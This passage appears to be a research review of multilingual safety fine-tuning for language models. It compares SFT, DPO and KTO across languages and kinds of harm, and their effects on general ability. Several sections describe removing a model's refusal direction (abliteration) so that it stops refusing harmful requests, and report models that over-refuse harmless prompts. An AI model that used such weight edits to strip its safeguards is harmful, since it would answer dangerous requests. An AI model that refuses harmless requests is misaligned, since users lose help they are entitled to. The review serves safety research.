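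To test whether these neurons cause toxic text, Li and colleagues lowered the 36 activations directly, without any training. The average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of just four neurons linked to sexual content turned harmless continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

This is good evidence that a small set of shared neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but it doesn't prove that DPO works only through them. The selection of neurons was also rough. The probe was right on 94.3% of held-out comments, but about 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so a classifier that called everything non-toxic would have been right almost as often. Li and colleagues could not assign a toxic theme to at least 13 of the 36 neurons. They also ran these tests only on mGPT, the model with the largest reduction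 in toxicity.

If the explanation is right, transfer should be stronger for languages the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with 200 toxic prompts available in every language. For each prompt, they checked whether the closest English prompt in the model's internal representation was its own translation. The share of correct matches had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.66 for the two BLOOM models and 0.78 for Llama-2.

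A correlation of 0.73 means that similarity to English accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages ranked highest on both measures, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Similarity to English, family relationship and the amount of pretraining text vary together here, so the correlation can't separate their effects. The scoring service supports only languages with a fair amount of text, which excludes languages such as Swahili and Yoruba.

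### A refusal direction shared across languages

Refusal seems to have its own mechanism that is shared across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave chat models harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. For each language, they subtracted the model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average state on harmful ones, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. Earlier work on English had found that such a direction controls refusal.

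When Wang and colleagues removed the English direction, the models also stopped refusing most harmful requests in the other languages. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect. Adding a direction made the models refuse more, although the effect was weaker in Yoruba.

A model can have the same refusal direction across languages and still fail to activate it in some of them. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in the models' internal states in English than in other languages. Harmful prompts that the models did not refuse lay between the two groups. This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that most of the refusal signal disappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. English safety training may therefore strengthen a refusal mechanism that all languages share but do little to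 help the model recognise a harmful request in Hausa.

### English only or twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested directly whether refusals transfer across languages, using DPO on the RefusEU pairs. The researchers started with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had modified to stop refusing. They trained each model on four selections of the data and tested it on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of the 12 languages.

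The table gives the average ASR over all 12 languages and over the six the paper classes as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Training data | Pairs | 70B, all 12 | 70B, low-resource | 8B, all 12 | 8B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.93% | 68.69% | 59.38% | 58.99% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.47% | 0.77% | 3.52% | 5.98% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.89% | 5.18% | 3.20% | 3.85% |
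| English only | 2,889 | 5.12% | 9.06% | 2.52% | 3.29% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.01% | 2.86% | 2.13% | 2.89% |

Training on English alone removed more than 90% of the failures in both models, but training on all 12 languages was still clearly better for the 70B model. After English-only training, its attack success rate was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12.

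For the 8B model, training on all 12 languages gave the highest average ASR of the four language selections, a full point above English-only training. This contradicts the paper's statement that training on all languages gave the lowest rates for both models. Its conclusion that English-only training isn't enough therefore rests on the 70B results.

The 8B result also appears on prompts outside RefusEU. On RTP-LX, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used, the 8B model's ASR was 0.99% after English-only training and 2.23% after training on all 12 languages. On another set of toxic prompts, the rates were nearly equal, at 3.03% and 3.04%. But each figure comes from a single training run, and another run with the same data might change the order of results this close.

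Oddly, the 70B model gained less than the 8B model from English training in the low-resource languages, even though it is better at them. One possible reason is that it received fewer training updates. The published settings imply batches of 24 pairs for the 8B model and 48 for the 70B model, if every processor handled its own pairs. English-only training would then have made about 360 updates to the 8B model and 180 to the 70B model, compared with almost 2,200 when the 70B model trained on all 12 languages. Some of the 70B model's gain from multilingual data may therefore come from more training. A run with 34,668 English pairs would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

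The language of the replies may be another reason. After English-only training, the 70B model almost always answered in the language of the prompt, while the 8B model did so for only about half of the prompts in the low-resource languages. A model that replies in English can reuse the refusals it learned in training, so some of the 8B model's apparent transfer may come from switching to English.

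Safety also carries over to English from other languages. Training on every language except English lowered the attack success rate in English from 81% to 2.4% for the 70B model and from 75% to 2.5% for the 8B model.

### Which languages transfer to which

The same study trained the 8B model on each language separately, using 2,889 pairs per language, and tested every version in all 12 languages. The third column below is an average calculated from the published results.

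| Training language | ASR in the same language | Average ASR in the other 11 | Lowest of the other 11 | Highest of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | Portuguese, 0.4% | Latvian, 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | Portuguese, 0.8% | Italian, 13.4% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | Czech, 2.6% | Latvian, 16.3% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | Slovenian, 3.6% | Latvian, 19.6% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% | Polish, 3.9% | Latvian, 18.8% |
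| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | Portuguese, 1.9% | Latvian, 23.8% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | English, 3.7% | Latvian, 25.8% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% | French, 6.1% | Latvian, 18.9% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% | Czech, 4.6% | English, 17.6% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | Spanish, 2.1% | Latvian, 26.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | French, 8.8% | English, 26.6% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | German, 11.3% | English, 35.0% |

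*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* concludes that safety transfers better between related languages, and some language pairs fit this pattern well. Training in Spanish improved safety more in Portuguese than in any third language, and vice versa. Slovak training worked best in Czech, Czech training in Polish, and Polish training in Slovenian.

In other cases, safety did not carry over better to closely related languages. French training left an ASR of 13.4% in Italian, a close relative, but only 1.9% in Slovak. Only Portuguese training left a higher ASR in Lithuanian than Latvian training did, even though Latvian is Lithuanian's closest relative in the set.

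Grouping the languages by family shows more clearly how much it matters that the training and test languages are related. The averages below cover the four Romance languages (French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) and the four Slavic ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian), excluding cases where the training and test languages were the same.

| Trained on one | Average ASR in Romance languages | Average ASR in Slavic languages |
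|---|---|---|
| Romance language | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Slavic language | 7.5% | 8.0% |

Training on a language from the same family lowered the ASR by about one point in both cases. Which language was used for training mattered much more: the average ASR in the other languages ranged from 2.7% after English training to 22.0% after Latvian training. A developer who can get data in only one language should probably choose the one the model knows best, even if another language is more closely related to the one the users speak.

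Flaws in the training pairs are unlikely to explain why Latvian did so badly. In the manual check of RefusEU, 63% of the rejected answers were actually dangerous in both Latvian and French, and French transferred better than any language except English. The model more likely learned less from Latvian text because it had seen so little of it in pretraining. Even so, Latvian training cut the average ASR in the other 11 languages from about 60% to 22%.

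Closeness to English also predicts refusals less well than it predicted toxic text. After training on English, the ASR was higher in French (4.3%) than in Polish (2.0%) or Slovenian (2.1%).

### Relearning refusal or learning it afresh

All of the RefusEU runs started from models that originally refused harmful requests but had been modified by abliteration, which finds the refusal direction and removes it from the model's weights. An abliterated model can still recognise harmful requests and write refusals, but the connection between the two is broken. If that connection runs along one direction shared by all languages, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, a little English training could restore it in every language at once. The RefusEU experiments would then overstate how well English training transfers in a model that has never learned to refuse.

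The results don't look like a simple repair, though. The table compares the English-only runs with unmodified Llama chat models.

| Model and test language | Ordinary chat model | Refusal removed | After English-only DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Slovenian | 33.7% | 58.2% | 2.1% |
| 8B, Latvian | 34.6% | 53.9% | 6.2% |
| 70B, Slovenian | 7.4% | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| 70B, Slovak | 2.4% | 72.1% | 13.5% |

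After English training, the 8B model was much safer in Slovenian and Latvian than it had been before abliteration, while the 70B model recovered only part of its safety in Slovenian and Slovak. If the training had only restored what abliteration removed, each model should have ended up close to its ordinary version. The 8B model must have gained something new, even if some of it was a habit of refusing in English. It may also have benefited from test prompts that resembled its training prompts.

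Existing knowledge probably still helped. One way to check would be to train a Llama model that has had no safety training on the same English pairs. Li and colleagues found strong transfer in mGPT and BLOOM, which had no safety training to recover, but only for toxic text. Most developers start from a chat model that already refuses in English, so neither an abliterated model nor one without safety training matches their situation exactly.

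### SFT on one language

Early results for SFT were discouraging. In 2024, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-2-7B on safety data in one language at a time and tested it in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. Training on a high-resource language reduced harmful answers only in high-resource languages, and training on a low-resource language, such as Hausa or Igbo, did not reduce them in either group.

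Shen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of low-resource text in pretraining. To test this, they repeated their multilingual SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with extra pretraining in many languages. The harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary Llama-2. But the rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

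These experiments are weak evidence about current models. The base Llama-2 gave a relevant answer to only a quarter of the prompts in low-resource languages, and a model that can't follow a request in Igbo is unlikely to learn from Igbo refusals. In RefusEU, by contrast, even training on Latvian helped every other language. The difference may come from the stronger models, from DPO or from the choice of languages, since Latvian has far more text available than Igbo.

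A small experiment from January 2026 found more transfer from English SFT. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English safety examples that include the reasoning behind each answer. Al Sahili trained one version on the English originals, a second on translated prompts with the reasoning still in English, and a third on translations of both.

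The table gives the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two tests, StrongREJECT and JBB.

| Training | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English-only SFT achieved about two thirds of the improvement that full translation did. Translating only the prompts gave nearly 90% of full translation's advantage over English-only training. Al Sahili emphasises the value of translating the reasoning as well, but this added 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other.

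The fully translated version also often did better than the English-only version on the English tests. The language of the data alone would not be expected to produce this result, but a larger training set may explain it. Translating 1,000 examples into four more languages gives up to 5,000, and Al Sahili reports no English-only run of the same size. RefusEU's 70B comparison has the same weakness. Al Sahili's project also lasted only five weeks and tested one small model with an automatic judge, so its figures are preliminary.

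English DPO removed more than 90% of the failures in the RefusEU models, but the two studies differ too much to show whether it transfers better than English SFT. Al Sahili used a much smaller model, a third as many examples and tests from outside the training data, while RefusEU's main test came from the same source as its training pairs.

### SFT and DPO on the same unseen languages

A fair comparison would train the same model on the same prompts with both methods and test it in languages left out of training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* comes closest, because it used the same data and range of settings for both methods. Six of its ten test languages were absent from the training data: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese.

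The averages below are calculated from the study's results for each language. The last three columns leave out Swahili, where the Qwen models still failed on nearly every prompt after either SFT or DPO.

| Model and test | Before, six unseen | SFT, six unseen | DPO, six unseen | Before, without Swahili | SFT, without Swahili | DPO, without Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | 28.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 20.8% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
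| Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.3% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, MultiJail | 21.2% | 35.2% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 23.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.6% | 37.7% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 25.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | 27.0% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 13.4% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 28.1% | 24.1% | 25.5% | 14.2% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MultiJail | 24.4% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
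| Qwen-2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 23.9% | 21.0% | 19.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

Averaged over all six unseen languages, DPO and SFT each have the lower attack success rate (ASR) in four of the eight rows. Excluding Swahili, DPO has the lower ASR in five rows and SFT in two, with one tie. DPO lowered the average ASR in every row, though sometimes by only about one point, while SFT raised it for Llama-2 on both tests.

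Qwen-2.5 gives the cleanest comparison of transfer, because SFT and DPO did about equally well in the languages they trained on. For this model, DPO's safety gains clearly carried over better to unseen languages. On MultiJail, SFT reduced the ASR by 59% in the training languages and DPO by 56%, but in the unseen languages other than Swahili, the reductions were 29% for SFT and 60% for DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reductions in the training languages were 49% for SFT and 50% for DPO, compared with 38% and 65% in the unseen ones.

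The Qwen-3 results show that this isn't a general rule. On MultiJail, SFT had a lower attack success rate than DPO in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, averaging 4.8% compared with 9.5%. But it nearly doubled the rate in Javanese, from 19.7% to 35.9%, which removed much of its overall advantage. With Llama-2, SFT likewise cut the MultiJail rate by more than half in Italian, Vietnamese and Korean but sharply raised it in Thai and Swahili.

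SFT therefore tends to have larger effects in unseen languages, both good and bad. This may be because it trains the model to write particular text in the training languages, and nothing in the loss preserves its ability in the others. DPO measures every change against the reference model, which may limit the damage. The failures include meaningless answers, so some of the increases in failures in Thai, Swahili and Javanese could be due to lost fluency rather than harmful advice.

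These results are apparently for DPO alone. Developers who run DPO after SFT, as Aakanksha and colleagues recommend, can't assume the same steadiness in languages they left out of training. If SFT has already damaged a model's Thai, DPO will use that model as its reference.

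## Universal harms and culturally specific harms

Safety training can carry over between kinds of harm as well as between languages. Aakanksha and colleagues tested this by training Aya 23 separately on global harms and on local, culturally specific ones. Unexpectedly, training on local harms alone produced their safest model.

### How the writers applied the labels

One Hindi prompt in the Aya collection, labelled "global", asks the model to act as a lawyer and defend the user against allegations of sexual harassment. A French prompt, labelled "local", asks for ideas on exposing incompetent police and cutting their funding. Both are mild enough that a helpful answer wouldn't necessarily do harm.

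The guidelines may have contributed to the many wrong labels among the submissions, because they direct writers to mark culturally sensitive prompts under question 4, which is about alphabets, rather than question 8, which is about global and local harm. The paper gives no error rate for the labels.

The local label also covers both harms specific to some languages or cultures and universal harms described with a local reference. Calling a baby a little monkey offends people only in some languages. But Aakanksha and colleagues also give a question about seppuku, a Japanese form of ritual suicide, as an example of local harm, while another question about suicide counts as global. Both questions involve the same harm, so a model that learns to handle one may well handle the other, and we should expect some transfer between the two labels.

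### Training on one kind of harm at a time

The researchers tested SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, training on global harms only, local harms only, and both. The table gives the rates of harmful output on native-written prompts for the 15% safety mixture. The starting rates are calculated from the published relative reductions.

| Method | Test prompts | Before training | Global only | Local only | Both |
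|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Local | 26.3% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| DPO after SFT | Local | 26.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| SFT | Global | 36.1% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| DPO after SFT | Global | 36.1% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Every version cut harmful answers by more than half on both tests, so safety transfers in both directions between universal and local harms. DPO after SFT did clearly best when trained on local harms alone. The choice of data mattered much less for SFT, whose harmful-answer rates varied by at most 1.7 points.

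With local-only training, the DPO stage made the model clearly safer than SFT had, by 3.3 points on local prompts and 3.0 on global ones. In the other cases, the two methods differed by at most 0.7 points.

The paper concludes that global harms are slightly easier to reduce than local ones, because training on both kinds lowered global harms by 64% and local harms by 60%. The trained model still gave harmful answers to a larger share of global prompts than of local ones, because its global rate started higher.

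### Why local-only training might have done best

Aakanksha and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that learning is shared between the two kinds of harm. Shared learning can explain why local training helps with global prompts, but not why it helps more than global training does, or why adding global examples to the local ones made the DPO model worse.

The amount of safety data is unlikely to explain why local-only training did best. The paper doesn't report how many safety examples the global-only and local-only runs used. The researchers probably didn't hold the number constant, since they suggest a larger volume of safety data as one reason why training on both kinds sometimes beat global-only training. They also believe that the full set contains more global than local examples. If they are right and each run simply left out the other kind, local-only training used fewer than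 half of the 5,457 safety examples.

Local prompts may be more varied because they mention different groups, events and customs in each language. But SFT should benefit from variety too, and its rate on local prompts was no lower after training on local prompts alone than after training on both kinds.

The local prompts may instead have produced better preference pairs. Models often detect global harms, so both answers in a pair may be refusals, which give DPO little to learn from. With a local harm, one model may detect the problem while the other does not. That would help DPO more than SFT, and it would explain why adding global pairs made results worse. This is a guess, but the researchers could test it by counting the pairs with exactly one unsafe answer in each half of the data.

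Random variation in which prompts were tested can't explain the result. Excluding the seeds, the test has about 1,490 local and 3,310 global prompts. For DPO after SFT, the gaps between local-only training and training on both kinds are nearly three and more than six times their standard errors. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each figure appears to come from a single run.

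GPT-4 may also be a poor judge of local harm, as the researchers acknowledge. Their human ratings don't separate global and local harms, so they can't show whether GPT-4 judges local harm poorly. If the model overlooks many local harms, all the local rates in the table are too low. However, local-only training had an even larger advantage on global prompts, where this weakness should matter less.

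The ablation is a good reason to include local examples in safety training, but without repeated runs on equal amounts of data, it does not justify leaving out global ones.

### The rise in local harm in French

After SFT followed by DPO, harmful answers to native-written French prompts fell by 32.1% overall, but harmful answers to the prompts about local harms increased. The paper shows the increase in a chart without giving numbers, and does not explain it.

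The overall fall in harmful answers must therefore come entirely from global prompts, which make up about 56% of the French test. If the French starting rates had the same ratio as the six-language averages, harmful answers to global prompts fell by at least half. French was the weakest language on this test mainly because of its local prompts.

A small increase could be due to chance, because the French test has only about 313 local prompts, which gives a margin of error of around seven points. But the average improvement on local prompts was about 16 points, and chance is unlikely to have hidden all of that.

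Some French prompts may be too debatable to score reliably. A model that has become more helpful might give a fuller answer to the request about police funding, which GPT-4 might then mark as harmful. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adding DPO to SFT also did more damage in French than in any other language on prompts translated from English. The French preference pairs may have been weaker.

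### Singlish and training without pairs

Local preference data often has only one answer for many prompts. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They compared SFT and DPO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad.

KTO is named after two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let *r* be the change in an answer's log probability since training began, and *z₀* an estimate of how far the whole model has moved, measured by KL divergence. With the weights used in the study, the loss is

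$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

Both losses start at 0.5. If β is 0.1 and *z₀* has reached 5, a good answer whose log probability has risen by 10 has a loss of 0.38, and a bad answer whose log probability has fallen by 10 has a loss of 0.18. The loss is calculated separately for each answer, so the developer doesn't need to pair good answers with bad ones.

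Lim and colleagues trained SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, which previously had no explicit safety training. They made the training prompts by placing comments from a Singaporean forum and Reddit in templates, such as a request to continue a conversation. Half of the 25,000 prompts were unsafe. For these, GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the good answer, and SEA-Lion's answer served as the bad one. The harmless prompts had only SEA-Lion's answer, marked good, so DPO couldn't use them.

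The first three result columns below come from 25,000 held-out Singlish prompts, half of them unsafe. The last comes from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups.

| Training | Toxic answers, unsafe prompts | Refusals, unsafe prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | Toxic answers, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
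| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| KTO alone | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| DPO after SFT | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| KTO after SFT | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| KTO after SFT, unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement, and the model refused very few harmless prompts. The model trained with DPO alone refused more than two thirds of them, because the preferred response in every training pair was a refusal. When KTO was also trained without harmless prompts, the model refused slightly more of them than the model trained with SFT and then DPO. KTO's advantage in this study therefore comes from the extra data it can use.

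Developers can also use harmless prompts in DPO by generating the missing answer. Neuwinger and colleagues paired helpful answers to harmless requests with refusals, instructing the model to refuse when it hadn't done so on its own. These made up 53,184 of their 58,272 preference pairs.

Lim and colleagues also tested KTO-S, a variant that adds *z₀* instead of subtracting it when an answer has become more likely. KTO-S made training smoother, but the model trained with it after SFT refused 4.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.0% for standard KTO.

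### What the 99% reduction measures

In *Safe at the Margins*, the rate of toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7% after SFT and KTO, an 83% reduction. The paper reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat that figure in their review, but it matches a different measure, the share of unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%.

After SFT and KTO, 99.6% of the answers counted as refusals and 8.7% as toxic, so at least 8.3% counted as both. Some refusals may have repeated an insult from the prompt, or the classifiers may have made mistakes. Toxic answers that were not refusals fell from at least 41.2% of unsafe prompts to at most 0.4%, a reduction of about 99%. The headline is therefore reasonable for toxic answers that were not refusals, but not for toxicity as the study defines it.

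The ToxiGen results resemble the transfer from local to global harms in the Aya study, since training on Singlish also reduced toxic answers to statements unrelated to Singapore. However, the version with the lowest rate of toxic answers refused 30.6% of harmless Singlish prompts, so some of the apparent transfer may be indiscriminate refusal.

### Other training on local harms

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) used a training set of 17,439 harmful questions specific to one of 11 cultures, 1,138 harmful questions that applied to all of them, and about 6,700 safe questions. They compared DPO with ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a penalty for the rejected answer and needs no reference model. The table gives attack success rates for single questions.

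| Model | Global, before | Global, DPO | Global, ORPO | Local, before | Local, DPO | Local, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 4B | 9.34% | 32.56% | 3.07% | 35.64% | 56.40% | 2.42% |
| Mistral, 7B | 17.69% | 14.74% | 3.07% | 71.96% | 38.67% | 2.35% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 36.12% | 11.55% | 1.23% | 34.99% | 14.11% | 2.17% |

DPO made Phi much less safe on both tests, so training on mostly local data doesn't guarantee that DPO will work. Some of the training pairs contained two safe answers, and pairs like these lowered refusal rates in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. ORPO's SFT term may have protected against this. DPO's loss rewards lowering the probability of the rejected answer, which contradicts Banerjee and colleagues' explanation that DPO has no mechanism for making unsafe answers less likely.

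They also report that Mistral's rate fell from 71.96% to 3.07%, but the first figure is from the local test before training and the second is from the global test afterwards. The correct local figure after ORPO is 2.35%.

A study of Hausa gives more evidence that pairs of safe answers suit SFT better than DPO. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, machine-translated 10,000 English examples into Hausa. People then corrected the Hausa in 3,000 of them, restored harmful meaning that the translation had softened, and replaced Western organisations and scenarios with local ones. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples lowered SFT's refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 24.5%. The rate for DPO after SFT was 11.0% with or without them, which the paper attributes to pairs with two safe answers. The study can't show which method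 reduced harm more, because the model refused every harmful prompt even before training, mostly in very poor Hausa.

Refusal is not always the right response to a local harm. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) expect a model to present several interpretations of a disputed historical event and to avoid treating supernatural claims as scientific fact. They also expect it to refuse to support regional separatism, a rule some people in the regions concerned might reject. They used SFT on 2,014 Indonesian examples, of which about 46% concerned local harms, and report a significant improvement in safety. Because they trained on the local and other examples together, the result doesn't show how much the local ones contributed.

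*SafeWorld* (2024) used DPO to teach an SFT model the cultural and legal rules of different places, training on 45,746 preference pairs. The resulting models outperformed GPT-4-turbo on the paper's own benchmark, even when GPT-4-turbo had the relevant rules in its prompt.

In the largest recent dataset, used by Neuwinger and colleagues, culturally localised harmful prompts accounted for 1.8% of the SFT training signal and 354 of the DPO pairs. None of the runs they compare isolates the effect of those prompts, so the results don't show whether local examples should make up a larger share of safety training.

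## What happens to general performance

Whether safety training with SFT or DPO makes a model worse at ordinary work depends on the training data and on what the researchers tested. The Aya training data consisted mostly of ordinary requests. GPT-4 preferred the trained models' everyday answers to the starting model's, but the trained models were worse at translation. In another study, which trained models on safety prompts alone, SFT reduced general knowledge in all four models tested, while DPO did so clearly in only one.

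### Win rates and ties in the Aya study

Aakanksha and colleagues measured general performance with Multilingual Dolly-200, a set of 200 general requests in each language. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's and could declare a tie. The table gives averages over the six languages for the 15% safety mixture. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

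| Training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 58.8% | 36.0% | 5.7% | 62.0% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 67.4% | 27.0% | 5.4% | 71.4% |
| DPO alone | 48.0% | 39.2% | 13.3% | 55.1% |
| DPO after SFT | 71.0% | 26.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

DPO alone won more comparisons than it lost, so its win rate of 48% does not indicate a decline in quality. It had by far the most ties, probably because its very low learning rate left many answers close to the starting model's.

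Ties also account for much of the gap between SFT and DPO after SFT. The model trained with both had a loss rate only 0.9 points lower, but its tie rate was 2.5 points lower. Excluding ties shrinks its lead from 3.6 points to 1.7. With about 1,200 comparisons per model, even the 3.6-point lead is slightly less than twice its standard error. The case for adding DPO to SFT in this study therefore rests on a fairly small difference, and the researchers did not compare the two models' answers directly.

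GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers in the training data, so a high win rate partly reflects how well a model has learned GPT-4's preferences. Native speakers rated the harmfulness of the answers but did not check the win rates.

Ordinary requests made up about 85% of this mixture, and many of the answers to them came from Command R+, a much larger model, so the gains in quality are not an effect of safety training. SFT on randomly chosen answers won 58.8% of its comparisons, which shows that imitating these answers improved quality even without preference labels.

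Aakanksha and colleagues reasonably conclude that teaching safe behaviour doesn't always harm general ability. But the win rates cover only one mixture, so we can't tell from them whether the 5,457 safety examples raised or lowered quality. They expected the 100% safety mixture to harm general performance, and a win rate for that mixture would have tested this.

### The same models translated worse

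The Aya study also tested translation on FLORES-200, a set of sentences with reference translations in many languages. The metric, spBLEU, measures how many short sequences of word pieces a model's translation shares with the reference. A higher score is better.

| Training | From English | Change | Into English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.29 | | 37.82 | |
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 28.48 | −3.81 | 31.50 | −6.32 |
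| SFT on preferred answers | 29.47 | −2.82 | 32.50 | −5.32 |
| DPO alone | 31.48 | −0.81 | 33.74 | −4.08 |
| DPO after SFT | 25.69 | −6.60 | 29.48 | −8.34 |

The model trained with DPO after SFT had the highest win rate but did worst at translation, losing about a fifth of its starting score in each translation direction. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "minimal degradation in general performance".

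Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of translation examples in the training data. That may explain part of it, but not why the losses differ widely between methods, since all of them lacked such examples. The general-purpose preference pairs may also have contributed. In four of the five non-English languages, the rejected answer was usually a machine translation, so DPO could have taught the model to avoid close translation. This would not explain the loss when translating into English. A model that has learned a chattier style may also add comments around a correct translation, which lowers the score. Reading a sample of the translations would show whether the model had lost ability or changed its style.

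### Training on safety prompts alone

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* used no general-purpose data. It measured knowledge with MMMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects in 15 languages, and mathematics with MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in each of 11 languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, SFT | Knowledge, DPO | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, DPO |
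|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.17 | 17.65 | 41.53 | 56.04 | 20.84 | 53.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.05 | 24.00 | 31.86 | 10.95 | 6.22 | 10.04 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 64.65 | 59.22 | 65.15 | 64.87 | 73.42 | 65.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.26 | 50.55 | 58.04 | 63.89 | 52.95 | 62.91 |

The paper reports an average mathematics score of 11.04 for Llama-2 after DPO, but the scores it lists for the 11 languages average 10.04. DPO therefore lowered the average slightly instead of raising it.

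After SFT, Llama-3 was no longer useful for the knowledge and mathematics tasks. On four-option knowledge questions, where guessing would score about 25%, it scored 5.1% in German, 5.0% in French and 2.9% in Yoruba. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and may have refused the questions or replied in the wrong format, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge it lost. Its mathematics score in Spanish fell from 62.0% to 2.4%, which also looks more like a failure to answer than forgotten arithmetic.

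DPO's smaller loss on Llama-3 was also uneven across languages. Knowledge scores fell by only 0.9 points in English, but by 19 in Swahili and nearly 18 in Yoruba.

Testing only in English can miss damage to performance in other languages. After SFT, Qwen-2.5's English scores were 2.1 points lower in knowledge and 1.2 points higher in mathematics, but its mathematics score fell from 76.8% to 25.2% in Thai and from 66.4% to 29.2% in Bengali. Bengali was one of the four training languages, so including a language in the safety data did not protect the model's other abilities in it.

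### Why Qwen-3 improved at mathematics

SFT raised Qwen-3's average mathematics score by 8.6 points, even though the training data contained safety prompts and no mathematics lessons. Most of the gain came from three languages:

| Language | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.6% | 92.8% | 58.4% |
| Chinese | 60.4% | 81.6% | 54.8% |
| Japanese | 59.2% | 76.4% | 58.8% |
| Average of the other eight | 67.8% | 69.6% | 68.4% |

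Before training, Qwen-3 scored 84.4% on the problems in Spanish but only 51.6% in English. Something about its English answers, such as their length or format, probably stopped the test from counting correct solutions, since the model is unlikely to be so much worse at arithmetic in English. Fine-tuning on short, complete answers could have fixed this without making the model any better at mathematics.

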